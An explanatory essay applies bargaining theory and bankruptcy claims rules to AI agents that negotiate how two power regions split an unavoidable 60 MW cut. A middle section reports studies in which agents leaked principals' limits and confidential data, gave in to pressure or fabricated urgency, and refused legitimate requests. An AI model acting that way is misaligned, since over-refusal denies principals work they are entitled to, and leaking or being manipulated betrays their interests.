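# How AI agents serving rival principals should negotiate the division of unavoidable harm

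## What is being divided, and on whose behalf

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, such as reading messages, operating software, writing to other people and closing deals. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A growing number of agents deal with strangers whose interests differ from their principal's. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) lists several such products, including Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses to ask about prices. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts, while the companies that use them are still working out how much authority to give them.

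In most of these negotiations both sides stand to gain, but sometimes they have to divide a loss. A power grid may run short, a storm may close half an airport's runways, or a ministry may have to cut its budget. Any settlement then leaves someone worse off, and the parties negotiate how much of the loss each will bear.

People faced this problem long before AI, and they don't always solve it. Seven US states draw water from the Colorado River, which has been in drought for 26 years. In 2022 the federal government began seeking a new consensus on the river's long-term operation but never got one, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). In August 2026 the government ordered cuts of 1.25 million acre-feet a year for Arizona, California and Nevada (ABC News, *Federal government orders steep Colorado River water cuts*, 2026).

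No agreement among the states could have refilled the river. Unavoidable harm is the smallest total loss possible even if the parties cooperate fully. Any loss beyond that is avoidable, and the clearest example is the extra damage caused when talks fail.

### A shortage of 60 megawatts

In a simple example, a grid operator is short of power and must cut a total of 60 megawatts (MW) of demand from two regions. North normally uses 100 MW and loses $2,000 for every megawatt cut. South uses 50 MW and loses $5,000 for every megawatt cut. Each region's utility has an AI agent, and the agents have a limited time to agree on a split. If they don't, the operator cuts 50 MW from each region.

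The fallback, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what happens to each party without an agreement. Here, it takes 100 MW off the grid when 60 MW would be enough, so 40 MW of the harm is avoidable. It also leaves South completely without power, and costs North $100,000 and South $250,000.

| Cut from North / South | North's loss | South's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 0 MW | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
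| 50 / 10 MW | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 40 / 20 MW | $80,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| 10 / 50 MW | $20,000 | $250,000 | $270,000 |
| 50 / 50 MW (no agreement) | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |

The cheapest way to cut 60 MW is to take all of it from North, so the unavoidable harm, measured in money, is $120,000. Adding the two columns assumes that a dollar lost hurts equally in both places, which is debatable. The fallback costs $230,000 more, partly because it cuts too much and partly because it cuts where a megawatt is most expensive to lose. Successful talks can also leave avoidable harm. The 40/20 split, for example, costs $60,000 more than necessary.

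North has no reason to accept the cheapest plan without a payment, since it would lose $120,000 under that plan and only $100,000 if the talks collapsed. Without payments, the agreements that leave neither side worse off than the fallback are those that take between 10 and 50 MW from North. A side payment, meaning money or credit that compensates a party for bearing more of the harm, can make the cheapest plan acceptable to North. North needs at least $20,000 to take the whole cut, and South would be better off paying anything up to $250,000 than facing the fallback. The difference is $230,000, which equals the harm that the agreement avoids. Theorists have proposed several rival rules, called bargaining solutions, for choosing a payment within this range.

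The unequal costs are realistic enough. Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) put the cost of a one-hour outage on the Texas grid at $3,964 per megawatt-hour for households and $22,721 for medium and large businesses, nearly six times as much.

The bargaining is less realistic, at least in an emergency. *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, explains that in a shortage ERCOT announces the total cut, and each of 20 transmission operators calculates its share from its percentage of the previous year's peak demand. State law, in the Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding*, requires such a formula. The operators don't bargain over their shares because the entire grid could black out for days or weeks if supply and demand stay out of balance.

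But the formula leaves out the cost of a lost megawatt. If North's and South's peaks were in the same two-to-one ratio as their normal use, the formula would put them in the 40/20 row. Bargaining would make more sense before a shortage, when the utilities could agree on who will stand in for whom and at what price.

### Why a better deal can fail, and four ways in which cases differ

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems go wrong, separates miscoordination, where agents with the same aims fail to act together, from conflict, where the aims differ but overlap. North and South belong under conflict because they disagree about every megawatt of the split but agree that the fallback is terrible. According to the survey, miscoordination will tend to go away as agents become more capable, but conflict may get worse.

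Real parties don't have the information in the table above. With it, two competent agents would surely settle. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, gives the standard explanations for why parties fight when a settlement would hurt less: neither can credibly commit to the deal, each is unsure how a fight would go and has reason to misrepresent its position, or they cannot divide the thing in dispute.

Two of those explanations are also among the four features that make one case harder than another: whether the harm can be split, whether money can compensate for it, whether each side's losses are private, and whether people outside the talks can be hurt. The basic North and South example is easy on all four.

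Megawatts can be divided into shares of almost any size, but an appointment can't be split. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulates a clinic whose calendar is already full, so fitting in an urgent patient means displacing someone else. Harm that can't be split can sometimes be shared by taking turns. A house is either connected or not, so Texas utilities rotate outages to limit how long any one customer goes without power.

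Money can make up for a factory's lost output, but it does little for someone whose ventilator stops, and a side payment to South's utility might never reach that person. Texas utilities generally give priority to hospitals, nursing homes and fire stations instead of putting a price on cutting them off, although these can still lose power in a severe enough shortage.

South's costs are private if only South knows that it loses $5,000 per megawatt. Its agent then has a motive to claim $9,000, and an outsider may not be able to check. ERCOT, for example, does not know where the critical customers on its own grid are. Independent studies are of limited help. Brattle's estimate for small businesses was $666,907 per megawatt-hour, which is so high partly because those firms use so little power.

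A deal can also harm people outside the talks. Suppose, for example, that North's share of the cut would stop a pumping station that supplies a third town with water. North and South could reach a deal that suits them both but cuts off the town's supply. The town has no agent in the negotiation, so its protection depends on an overseer, meaning whoever can set rules for the negotiation or review it. An overseer may be a principal, the operator of a shared system (here the grid operator) or a regulator.

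### One allocator or several agents

Why would anyone hold talks that can waste $230,000 when a single allocator serving both regions could pick the cheapest row?

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) offers a theory of how such an allocator should behave. It starts from the common view that an agent with several principals should choose an efficient policy, one that nobody can improve for one principal without making another worse off. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, if the principals share the same beliefs about the world, choosing such a policy means giving each principal's interests a fixed weight and maximising the weighted sum.

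The weights are where the trouble starts. Let *x* be the megawatts cut from North and *w* the weight on North's interests, between 0 and 1. The allocator then minimises

*w* × 2,000 × *x* + (1 − *w*) × 5,000 × (60 − *x*).

If *w* is below 5/7, the formula takes all 60 MW from North. If *w* is above 5/7, South loses all its power and North gives up only 10 MW. At exactly 5/7, every split between these two scores the same, so the formula can't determine which to use. The allocator doesn't end the dispute, because the two utilities now have to negotiate over *w*, and North would turn down equal weights for the same reason it turned down the cheapest plan.

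*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) argues that if the parties cannot agree on a shared machine's policy, they may each get their own machine, and the machines will compete. A couple could end up with household robots working against each other, and two states could end up in an arms race. Critch also showed that fixed weights are generally no longer efficient once the parties hold different beliefs. Suppose North expects the shortage to end by noon and South expects it to last all night. Each will give up priority in the future it considers unlikely in return for more priority in the one it expects. An efficient policy therefore shifts weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed.

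This makes a shared system more attractive to each owner in advance, which matters because they must agree to it before it can exist. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) suggests that people might want to share an assistant across an office team, robots within a family, or a security system between companies or nations.

The practical case for a single allocator is strong. It decides quickly, there are no negotiations to break down, and Paliskara and colleagues found that a single coordinator produced better group outcomes than separate agents in all four of their simulated settings.

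The case for separate agents is mostly about authority and consent. An allocator needs power over everyone who will bear a loss. On the Colorado River, the Interior Department had less legal authority over the four upstream states than over the downstream ones, so it ordered no reductions upstream and could only ask those states to cooperate. A party that has to accept someone else's decision may also keep fighting it. In October 2026, Arizona joined a lawsuit against the federal plan, alleging that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*).

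Negotiation does not solve that problem either. In a voluntary agreement in May, the states themselves had divided the federal reduction, with Arizona taking 760,000 acre-feet of the cut, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. That agreement evidently did not settle the quarrel over the plan.

A single allocator looks better where the principals already trust it and have settled the weights in advance. Elsewhere a mixture is more plausible, as with the river. The government fixed the total, the three states supplied the split, and the Bureau of Reclamation promises "priority consideration" to consensus recommendations in later rounds. For North and South, the operator likewise sets the 60 MW and the fallback, and the agents bargain over the rest.

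### What loyalty asks of an agent

Separate agents are worth having only if each one represents its principal. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) takes five duties from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of US law on human agents. An agent must not bind its principal to terms worse than the principal's limit (loyalty in the narrow sense), must stay within its authority, must keep confidences, must make no false claims on the principal's behalf, and must pursue the remedies open to it. Loyalty in the broad sense covers all five duties, so it does not include lying for the principal.

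An agent's mandate is the set of limits its principal places on what it may offer, accept and disclose. In Liu's tests, the mandate divided terms into those the agent could accept alone, those it had to ask about, and those it had to refuse. South's utility might let its agent accept any cut up to 15 MW, require it to ask about anything larger, and forbid it to accept a total blackout.

Agents can fail at this in quite different ways, and Li and Shi sort the failures into six kinds. Carried over to the power cut, South's agent might:

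- reveal that South would pay up to $250,000 to avoid the fallback;
- give in when North's agent says "take 30 or we're done";
- reveal no figure but let slip that South is desperate to settle;
- keep quiet in the talks and then put the secret into the draft agreement;
- name the hospital that told South in confidence about its failing generator;
- become so guarded that it refuses to summarise South's own data for South.

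An agent can also go wrong because of what it believes. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) defines loyalty as control over information in both directions. The agent must not leak what an opponent could exploit, and it must not let manipulative material displace the evidence its principal authorised it to use. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental, and it changed its financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency.

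These failures are common. Liu ran 17 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) through simulated disputes over refunds, bills, deposits and sales. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached authority, confidentiality or loyalty in the narrow sense. In 16 of the 17 models, agents stated their principal's limit to the other side more often than they broke it.

That kind of honesty can wipe out an agent's gain. A simple rule-based agent captured 70% of the available gain on average, but it captured nothing when Liu added one sentence disclosing its limit. This is a worst case, because Liu scripted the opponent to exploit any disclosed limit to the full, which current AI opponents often fail to do. The models were also fairly small, and none was a frontier system. Still, the same mechanism applies directly to losses. If South's agent discloses the $250,000 figure, North's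 agent can demand that full amount for taking the whole cut, which leaves South exactly as badly off as if the talks had failed.

Silence can also harm the principal. When Li and Shi tested 13 frontier models, nine failed their principal in under a fifth of cases, while three failed in more than half, almost entirely by refusing legitimate requests. An agent that refuses everything in a sale loses a deal, but between North and South it triggers the fallback and $350,000 of losses.

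Evidence from sales and refunds may mislead about what an agent should keep secret. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that an agent must share to complete a task from information that an opponent could exploit. A seller's minimum price belongs only to the second category, and nobody gets hurt if it stays secret. South's figure of $5,000 per megawatt belongs to both. North's agent can use it to demand a larger payment, but unless somebody learns that losing a megawatt costs South more, the cut may well fall where it does the most damage.

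## Rules for splitting one loss between two parties

Even if the two agents know every figure in the table for North and South, including each other's costs, they still have to choose a row. Economists have proposed two families of rules for choosing one. Bargaining solutions start from the fallback and divide what the parties gain by avoiding it. Claims rules start from what each party would normally receive and divide the shortfall. The fallback and the cost of a lost megawatt don't affect the result under claims rules.

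Let *x* be the megawatts cut from North, so South loses 60 − *x*. Depending on the rule, *x* ranges from 21.4 to 60.

### Measuring from the fallback

Economists developed bargaining theory to divide gains, but it also applies to losses. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who can both benefit from a deal, such as Bill and Jack, who swap a book and a bat for a pen and a knife. Nash measured each person's gain from what they would have if the two failed to cooperate. A power cut leaves nobody better off than before it, but a deal still counts as a gain if it leaves both sides better off than they would be without one.

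At the fallback North loses $100,000 and South loses $250,000. In thousands of dollars, a deal that cuts *x* megawatts from North therefore gives them gains of

North: 100 − 2*x*

South: 250 − 5(60 − *x*) = 5*x* − 50.

Both gains are positive when *x* is between 10 and 50, the same range as before.

Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences, which real agents often aren't. But *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) explains that a bargaining solution can predict what negotiators will agree on or recommend what an arbitrator should propose. The second use doesn't require the negotiators to meet Nash's assumptions.

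### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules

The Nash rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains:

maximise (100 − 2*x*)(5*x* − 50).

This equals 10(50 − *x*)(*x* − 10), which is zero at both ends of the range and peaks halfway between them, at *x* = 30. At that point, North loses $60,000 and South loses $150,000. Compared with the fallback, North gains $40,000 and South gains $100,000.

Why multiply the gains? Nash's answer was that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

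- Efficiency: the chosen deal is always efficient.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's gains in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the chosen deal is still possible, it remains the choice.

An efficient deal need not be the cheapest. If no money changes hands, every split that cuts exactly 60 MW is efficient, because shifting a megawatt of cuts from one party to the other always hurts the party that takes it on. The 30/30 split costs $210,000 in total, which is $90,000 more than the unavoidable harm. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that Nash could have derived the same rule by replacing efficiency with the requirement that both parties do better than their fallback.

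The first three axioms are enough to settle the North and South example. If we measure North's gains in units of $40,000 and South's in units of $100,000, the two gains add up to 2 at every split, and each side's options mirror the other's. By symmetry, each side gets 1 unit, so *x* = 30.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different set of four axioms, which keeps those three and replaces contraction independence. Their rule looks at the most each party could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. For North that is $80,000, at *x* = 10, and for South it is $200,000, at *x* = 50. The rule then gives both parties the same fraction of their best case:

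(100 − 2*x*)/80 = (5*x* − 50)/200.

The solution is again *x* = 30, and each side gets half of its best case. The two rules give the same result here because the trade-off is constant. Each megawatt moved from South to North costs North $2,000 and saves South $5,000.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give different answers when the options are lopsided. Suppose a contract forbids cutting North by more than 35 MW. The 30/30 split is still possible, so the Nash rule still picks it. But the limit reduces South's best case to $125,000, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now takes only 25.4 MW from North. North benefits from the removal of an option that neither rule would have chosen. An agent that knew its opponent would follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could deliberately acquire such limits.

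The Nash rule also has an awkward case, in which better options leave one party worse off. *A Solution to Bargaining Problem on Divisible Goods* (Deng, 2014) shows this with a version of Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection in which each of two players can gain at most 100. At first the Nash rule gives them 75 each. Then the options improve, so that whatever the first player receives, the second can have at least as much as before. The Nash rule now gives the first player 100 and the second only 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement axiom, individual monotonicity, rules this out by requiring that new options not hurt a party if they do not change the most the other party could gain. Their rule would give both players about 77 under the improved options.

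For a power cut, though, the disagreement between these two rules matters less than the fact that neither depends on the cost of a megawatt. If South lost $50,000 per megawatt instead of $5,000, both rules would still cut 30 MW from each region, because under scale invariance the change is equivalent to a switch of units.

### Equal gains, equal losses and least total cost

The equal-gain rule, which economists call the egalitarian solution, does depend on those costs. Setting 100 − 2*x* equal to 5*x* − 50 gives *x* = 21.4, and each side gains about $57,000. Kıbrıs traces the rule's axioms to a 1977 paper by Kalai. The most distinctive axiom is strong monotonicity, which means no party loses when the set of possible deals expands. This is useful in an emergency because neither side has a reason to hide an option that would help.

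But equal gains can leave very unequal losses. Under this rule, North loses $43,000 and South loses $193,000. The $150,000 gap is the same as at the fallback, because the rule reduces both losses by the same amount.

An equal-loss rule depends on what the parties count as a loss. The simplest version compares each party with its normal supply. Setting 2*x* equal to 5(60 − *x*) gives *x* = 42.9, and each region loses about $86,000. The version in bargaining theory, which Chun introduced in 1988, instead measures how far each party falls short of its best case in the talks:

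80 − (100 − 2*x*) = 200 − (5*x* − 50).

This gives *x* = 38.6, with each side about $57,000 short of what it could have hoped for.

Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, treats equal gains and Chun's equal losses as two reasonable ideas of fairness that an arbitrator might want to balance. With two parties, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is scale invariant and always gives each party at least as much as the worse of those two rules would give it. In the example, its figure of 30 is exactly halfway between the other rules' 21.4 and 38.6. No rule meets both conditions with three or more parties, so two-party results should not be assumed to hold for a whole grid.

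The least-total-cost rule, called the utilitarian solution, minimises the sum of the losses:

2*x* + 5(60 − *x*) = 300 − 3*x*.

Every megawatt shifted onto North saves $3,000, so the rule raises *x* to 60, the plan that North would refuse without a payment. The rule can produce such deals because its formula doesn't include the fallback. If the arbitrator considers only deals that both sides would accept, the answer becomes *x* = 50, which gives South the entire $200,000 gain and North nothing.

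This problem also arises outside electricity. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pool data they have each paid to collect. The total cost is lowest when the agents with the cheapest access do most of the collecting, but this can leave them worse off than if they had worked alone. The paper's benchmark is therefore the lowest total cost that leaves nobody worse off than working alone. Its mechanism uses no money, but parties that can pay each other can still use the cheapest plan.

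### If South can pay North

With side payments, the agents can decide where to make the cut separately from who bears its cost. North takes the whole 60 MW cut, which saves $230,000 compared with the fallback. Every dollar South gives up reaches North, so the options are symmetrical in dollars. Nash pointed out that his solution gives both sides the same money profit when money is a good measure of what they want. The Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal-gain and Chun's equal-loss rules all give the same division.

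Each side should therefore end up $115,000 better off than at the fallback. South pays $135,000 instead of losing $250,000. North loses $120,000 from the cut and receives $135,000, so it finishes $15,000 better off than if there had been no shortage.

It may be acceptable for North to profit from an emergency. South has no complaint if it compares the deal with the fallback. North accepted a blackout it could have refused, and its customers may have suffered harm that the $2,000 figure doesn't include. The chance of a profit might also encourage North to sign up customers who can switch off at short notice.

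The trouble is where the $15,000 comes from. Under an equal split, North's final position is

(South's fallback loss − North's fallback loss − unavoidable harm) / 2,

or (250 − 100 − 120)/2 = 15. For every extra $1,000 that South stands to lose if the talks fail, North receives another $500. North's profit is a return on South's vulnerability, and it gives North a motive to make the fallback worse for South, a danger that belongs with threats and commitments.

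Capping the payment at $120,000 would remove North's profit without endangering the deal, because North would break even on the emergency and still be $100,000 better off than at the fallback. A payment of $60,000 would split the unavoidable harm equally between the two regions. Both amounts are well within the range of $20,000 to $250,000 that the two sides could accept.

A cap seems right for a deal struck during the shortage, when South can't buy from anyone else. The case for a cap is weaker if the utilities set the price months earlier and South could have bought the same service elsewhere. North's $15,000 then looks more like an ordinary profit for standing by.

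### Claims rules

All of the rules so far, except least total cost and equal losses from normal supply, depend on what happens if talks fail. Creditors of a bankrupt firm usually argue instead about what the firm owes them. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates the formal study of such disputes to a 1982 paper by O'Neill. In the model, an endowment is too small to cover all the claims on it, and no claimant may receive more than its claim or less than zero.

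In the power cut, the endowment is the 90 MW still available, and the claims are the regions' normal use, 100 MW and 50 MW. Most of the literature focuses on four rules.

The proportional rule gives each party the same fraction of its claim. Here the fraction is 90/150, or 60%, so North receives 60 MW, a cut of 40 MW, and South receives 30 MW, a cut of 20 MW. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) calls it the most widely used rule in practice. The Texas formula is a version of it.

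Constrained equal awards gives each party the same amount, but never more than it claimed. Half of 90 is 45, which is within both claims, so each region receives 45 MW, and the cuts are 55 MW and 5 MW.

Constrained equal losses takes the same amount from everyone, except that nobody ends up below zero. Each region loses 30 MW.

The Talmud rule is simplest with two claimants. South claims only 50 of the 90 MW, so it concedes the other 40 MW to North. North claims more than the whole supply and concedes nothing. They split the contested 50 MW equally, so North receives 65 MW after a cut of 35, and South receives 25 MW after a cut of 25.

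The last rule solved an old puzzle. The Talmud describes an estate too small to pay three claims of 100, 200 and 300. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* recounts that if the estate is 300, the claimants get 50, 100 and 150, which looks proportional. But if it is only 100, they get equal shares. In 1985 Aumann and Maschler found that in each case, any two claimants divide their combined share by that rule, conceding what they don't claim and splitting the rest.

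With two parties, several other rules give the same answer, according to Calo-Blanco (2026), in *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems*. One is O'Neill's random-arrival rule, under which claimants arrive in random order, take as much of their claim as is left, and are awarded their average over all the orders. North takes all 90 MW if it arrives first, and gets the remaining 40 if South arrives first and takes 50. On average, North gets 65 MW and South gets 25.

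| Rule, without payments | Cut from North / South | North's loss | South's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total cost | 60 / 0 MW | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Equal awards | 55 / 5 MW | $110,000 | $25,000 | $135,000 |
| Equal money losses from normal supply | 42.9 / 17.1 MW | $86,000 | $86,000 | $171,000 |
| Proportional | 40 / 20 MW | $80,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| Equal losses from best case (Chun) | 38.6 / 21.4 MW | $77,000 | $107,000 | $184,000 |
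| Talmud | 35 / 25 MW | $70,000 | $125,000 | $195,000 |
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal cuts | 30 / 30 MW | $60,000 | $150,000 | $210,000 |
| Equal gains | 21.4 / 38.6 MW | $43,000 | $193,000 | $236,000 |

North would reject equal awards in a real negotiation, because it loses $110,000 under that rule and would rather let the talks fail. A claims rule can produce a split that one party would reject, for the same reason that the least-total-cost rule can.

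The choice between equal awards and equal losses depends mostly on whether the parties describe the problem as sharing the remaining supply, which gives each 45 MW, or sharing the cut, which takes 30 MW from each. The two rules are duals, meaning that one divides the supply in the way the other divides the cut. North's agent will probably talk about the cut and South's about the supply. The proportional and Talmud rules each give the same result under both descriptions.

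Axioms also support each rule. With two claimants, the Talmud rule is the only one that is its own dual and guarantees each claimant at least half of its claim, or half of the supply if that is smaller. This guarantees South 25 MW, which is exactly what it gets, while equal losses would leave it with 20 MW. Equal awards is the only two-claimant rule that both ensures a larger claim never reduces the claimant's award and gives a claimant its full claim whenever the supply would cover everyone if larger claims were reduced to match its own. South would therefore keep all of its 50 MW if the supply were 100 MW or more.

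O'Neill argued for the proportional rule because it gives nobody a reason to split up or merge. Suppose North registers as two utilities of 50 MW each. Under equal awards, the supply is divided three ways, North's two halves receive 60 MW between them, and North's total cut drops from 55 MW to 40 MW. Under the proportional rule, North's cut is 40 MW whether or not it splits. An owner who can register a second AI agent could easily use the same trick.

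None of these rules removes the incentive to exaggerate a claim, because a bigger claim never reduces a party's award and may increase it.

### Power, entitlement and need

The main argument for following bargaining power is that the parties will follow it anyway. Kıbrıs describes a model in which two sides take turns making offers, and as they become more patient, their deal approaches the Nash rule's division. If an arbitrator proposes something much worse for North, North's agent may prefer to keep haggling. A weighted version of the Nash rule covers parties of unequal power. If *p* is North's share of the power, between 0 and 1, North gives up 50 − 40*p* MW, or 20 MW if it has three-quarters of the power.

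Bargaining power is, however, a flawed standard of fairness, because it gives a worse deal to the party that is more afraid of failure. Suppose the first megawatts restored after a total blackout matter most to South, because they run its hospitals and water pumps, and each further megawatt matters less. A simple way to model this is to have South's satisfaction rise with the square root of its gain. The Nash rule then cuts South by 36.7 MW instead of 30, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule cuts it by 34.7 MW. The same thing happens in a quite different model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), where each side chooses how tough to be at the risk of a breakdown, and the more risk-averse side gets a smaller share. This may be tolerable when the parties are dividing a profit, but in a blackout it shifts more of the harm to the side least able to bear the worst case.

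Bargaining solutions also don't take history into account. They give the same answer for any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same fallback. Kıbrıs calls this feature welfarism and notes it as a point of criticism. If North's utility had caused the shortage by skipping maintenance, the Nash rule would still split the cut 30/30.

Claims rules begin with an entitlement, which someone has to define. Normal use is a convenient measure, but it penalises a region that has spent money on saving electricity, because using less reduces its claim. If entitlement depends on seniority, the senior party is served first. If South were senior, it would keep all 50 MW and North would take the full cut of 60 MW. If North were senior, it would take all 90 MW and South would get none.

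Calo-Blanco's paper proposes a less drastic change, which is to guarantee one party a minimum before applying the ordinary rule. Suppose South's hospitals and pumps need 20 MW. South gets that first, leaving 70 MW to divide between North's claim of 100 MW and South's remaining claim of 30 MW. Proportional division gives South another 16.2 MW. The final cuts are 46.2 MW for North and 13.8 MW for South, compared with 40 MW and 20 MW without the guarantee.

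That guarantee is also the best way to account for need in a claims rule, because megawatts alone are a poor measure of need. Equal awards protects the party with the smaller claim. Here that is South, which also has more to lose, so the rule looks humane. If the two regions' costs were swapped, the same 55/5 cut would cost $285,000, while a better split could cost $150,000.

People seem to think that need should affect the choice of rule. Thomson reports a study by Bosmans and Schokkaert in which respondents favoured divisions closer to proportional when investors shared the remains of a bankrupt firm, and closer to equal when retirees shared a shortfall in their pensions. Pensioners' needs are only one possible explanation, but the difference still counts against writing a single rule into every agent.

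### Comparing North's harm with South's

These rules differ most fundamentally in whether they require South's harm to be comparable with North's. Rachmilevitch (2012) divides the bargaining solutions on this point in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules need no comparison, but the equal-gain, equal-loss and utilitarian rules do, because they add or equate the two parties' gains or losses.

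Avoiding the comparison has some appeal as a principle of justice. When parties divide something good, scale invariance means that one party's share doesn't depend on how intensely the other wants it, so nobody can take advantage of a partner who cares less. It also gives an agent less to lie about. But it is hard to defend when the parties are dividing harm. A rule that cuts the same 30 MW from South whether each lost megawatt costs South $5,000 or $50,000 takes no account of that cost, which is probably what an overseer would most want to know.

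The starting point for the comparison also matters. If South's cost rises to $50,000 per megawatt, the equal-gain rule increases South's cut from 38.6 MW to 48.5 MW. Each megawatt restored now counts as such a large gain over the fallback that South needs only a few to match North's gain. Equalizing money losses from normal supply moves South's cut in the sensible direction, from 17.1 MW down to 2.3 MW, but North would refuse that split without a payment because its own cut would be 57.7 MW. For sharing harm without payments, equal gains therefore looks like the worst of the rules considered here.

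Measuring harm in dollars is also open to dispute. If the cost of an outage is estimated from what customers would pay to avoid it, a rich region's inconvenience can count for more than a poor region's hardship. With Brattle's estimates for Texas, a rule that minimised the total cost would cut power to homes before offices. An overseer could give some losses extra weight, but would then have to defend the weights. Comparing different kinds of harm, such as lost output and lost lives, is harder still.

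Combining the two families avoids some of the faults each has alone. If the operator announces that failed talks will lead to the proportional cut of 40/20, instead of a 50 MW cut to each region, the agents can trade from there. North needs at least $40,000 to take on South's 20 MW, and South would pay up to $100,000 to avoid that cut. If they agree on the midpoint, South pays North $70,000. North ends up $50,000 worse off than normal and South $70,000 worse off. The total loss is the unavoidable $120,000, and neither region profits from the emergency.

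The agents, or the operator, would still have to choose the claims rule. North would bear $15,000 of the $120,000 if the same procedure started from equal cuts of 30/30, and $102,500 if it started from equal awards.

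## Harms that differ in kind or cannot be split

So far North and South have had one kind of harm to share, and they could divide it in any proportion. Suppose the grid now needs two outages, one in the daytime and one in the evening. The evening outage would hurt North three times as much as the daytime one, and for South it is the other way round. The regions can still divide each outage in any proportion, but they now have to agree on who takes which outage as well as who takes more overall.

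### Why a bad is not a good with a minus sign

Economists call things that nobody wants but somebody must take "bads" or "chores". A region that takes 30% of an outage is exempt from the other 70%, so dividing a bad also divides exemptions from it. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Competitive division of a mixed manna* why these exemptions cannot always be treated as ordinary goods. If three regions must cover one outage, there are two whole exemptions to divide, but no region can use more than one, a limit that ordinary goods don't have. With only two regions, there is one exemption per outage, so the limit makes no difference.

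The trouble shows up in the competitive rule with equal budgets, a leading method for dividing goods without real payments. Every party gets the same amount of pretend money, and the rule looks for prices at which each party can buy the bundle it likes best and nothing is left over. For bads, the prices become wages. Each party has to earn the same pretend amount, say 1, by taking on harm, and it picks the least painful way to earn it. With two harms, a party that would suffer *d*₁ and *d*₂ from taking the whole of each chooses shares *z*₁ and *z*₂ to

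minimise *d*₁*z*₁ + *d*₂*z*₂, subject to *p*₁*z*₁ + *p*₂*z*₂ ≥ 1,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the wages. The wages are right when the parties' shares of each harm add up to exactly one whole. The result is efficient. It is also envy-free, meaning that no party would prefer another's bundle to its own, because it could have earned its 1 by choosing that bundle.

For goods, this rule selects the single division with the largest product of utilities, which is the Nash solution when the parties get nothing if they fail to agree. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for bads, the rule selects every critical point of the product of disutilities (the parties' burdens) on the efficient frontier. These critical points can be local peaks, local troughs or saddle points (Brânzei and Sandomirskiy, 2019, *Algorithms for Competitive Division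 of Chores*). Minimising the product would not work, because it is zero whenever one party escapes all the harm.

### Two outages, three competitive divisions

Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *Dividing Bads is Harder than Dividing Goods*, give an example that fits the two outages. Count each region's burden in its own units, so that its easier outage costs it 1 and its harder outage costs it 3. There are three competitive divisions:

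| Daytime outage, North / South | Evening outage, North / South | North's burden | South's burden | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% / 0% | 33% / 67% | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 67% / 33% | 0% / 100% | 0.67 | 2 | 1.33 |

In the top row both outages pay a wage of 1, and each region takes the one it minds less. In the middle row the daytime outage pays 0.5 and the evening outage pays 1.5. North takes the whole daytime outage and a third of the evening one, earning 0.5 from each. South earns its 1 from the rest of the evening outage. At these wages, neither region can earn its 1 in a way it minds less.

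All three are critical points. If North starts from the top row and takes a share *t* of the evening outage, the product of burdens is (1 + 3*t*)(1 − *t*). This rises from 1 to a peak of 1.33 at *t* = 1/3, then falls to zero when North takes all of it. The same happens in the other direction, so the even division is a local minimum between two peaks.

All three divisions are efficient and envy-free, but they are not equally good. If the regions had halved both outages, each would have had a burden of 2. The division in the middle row leaves North with that same burden and gives South all the improvement. If the harder outage were a burden of 99 instead of 3, the worse-off region in the lopsided divisions would have a burden of 50, while the even division would still leave each region with a burden of 1.

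North's agent can propose the bottom row and South's the middle row, and each can truthfully call its proposal efficient, envy-free and competitive. Both sides can then justify continuing to haggle under a rule meant to end the haggling. The principals therefore need to agree on a tie-break before their agents know which harms are coming.

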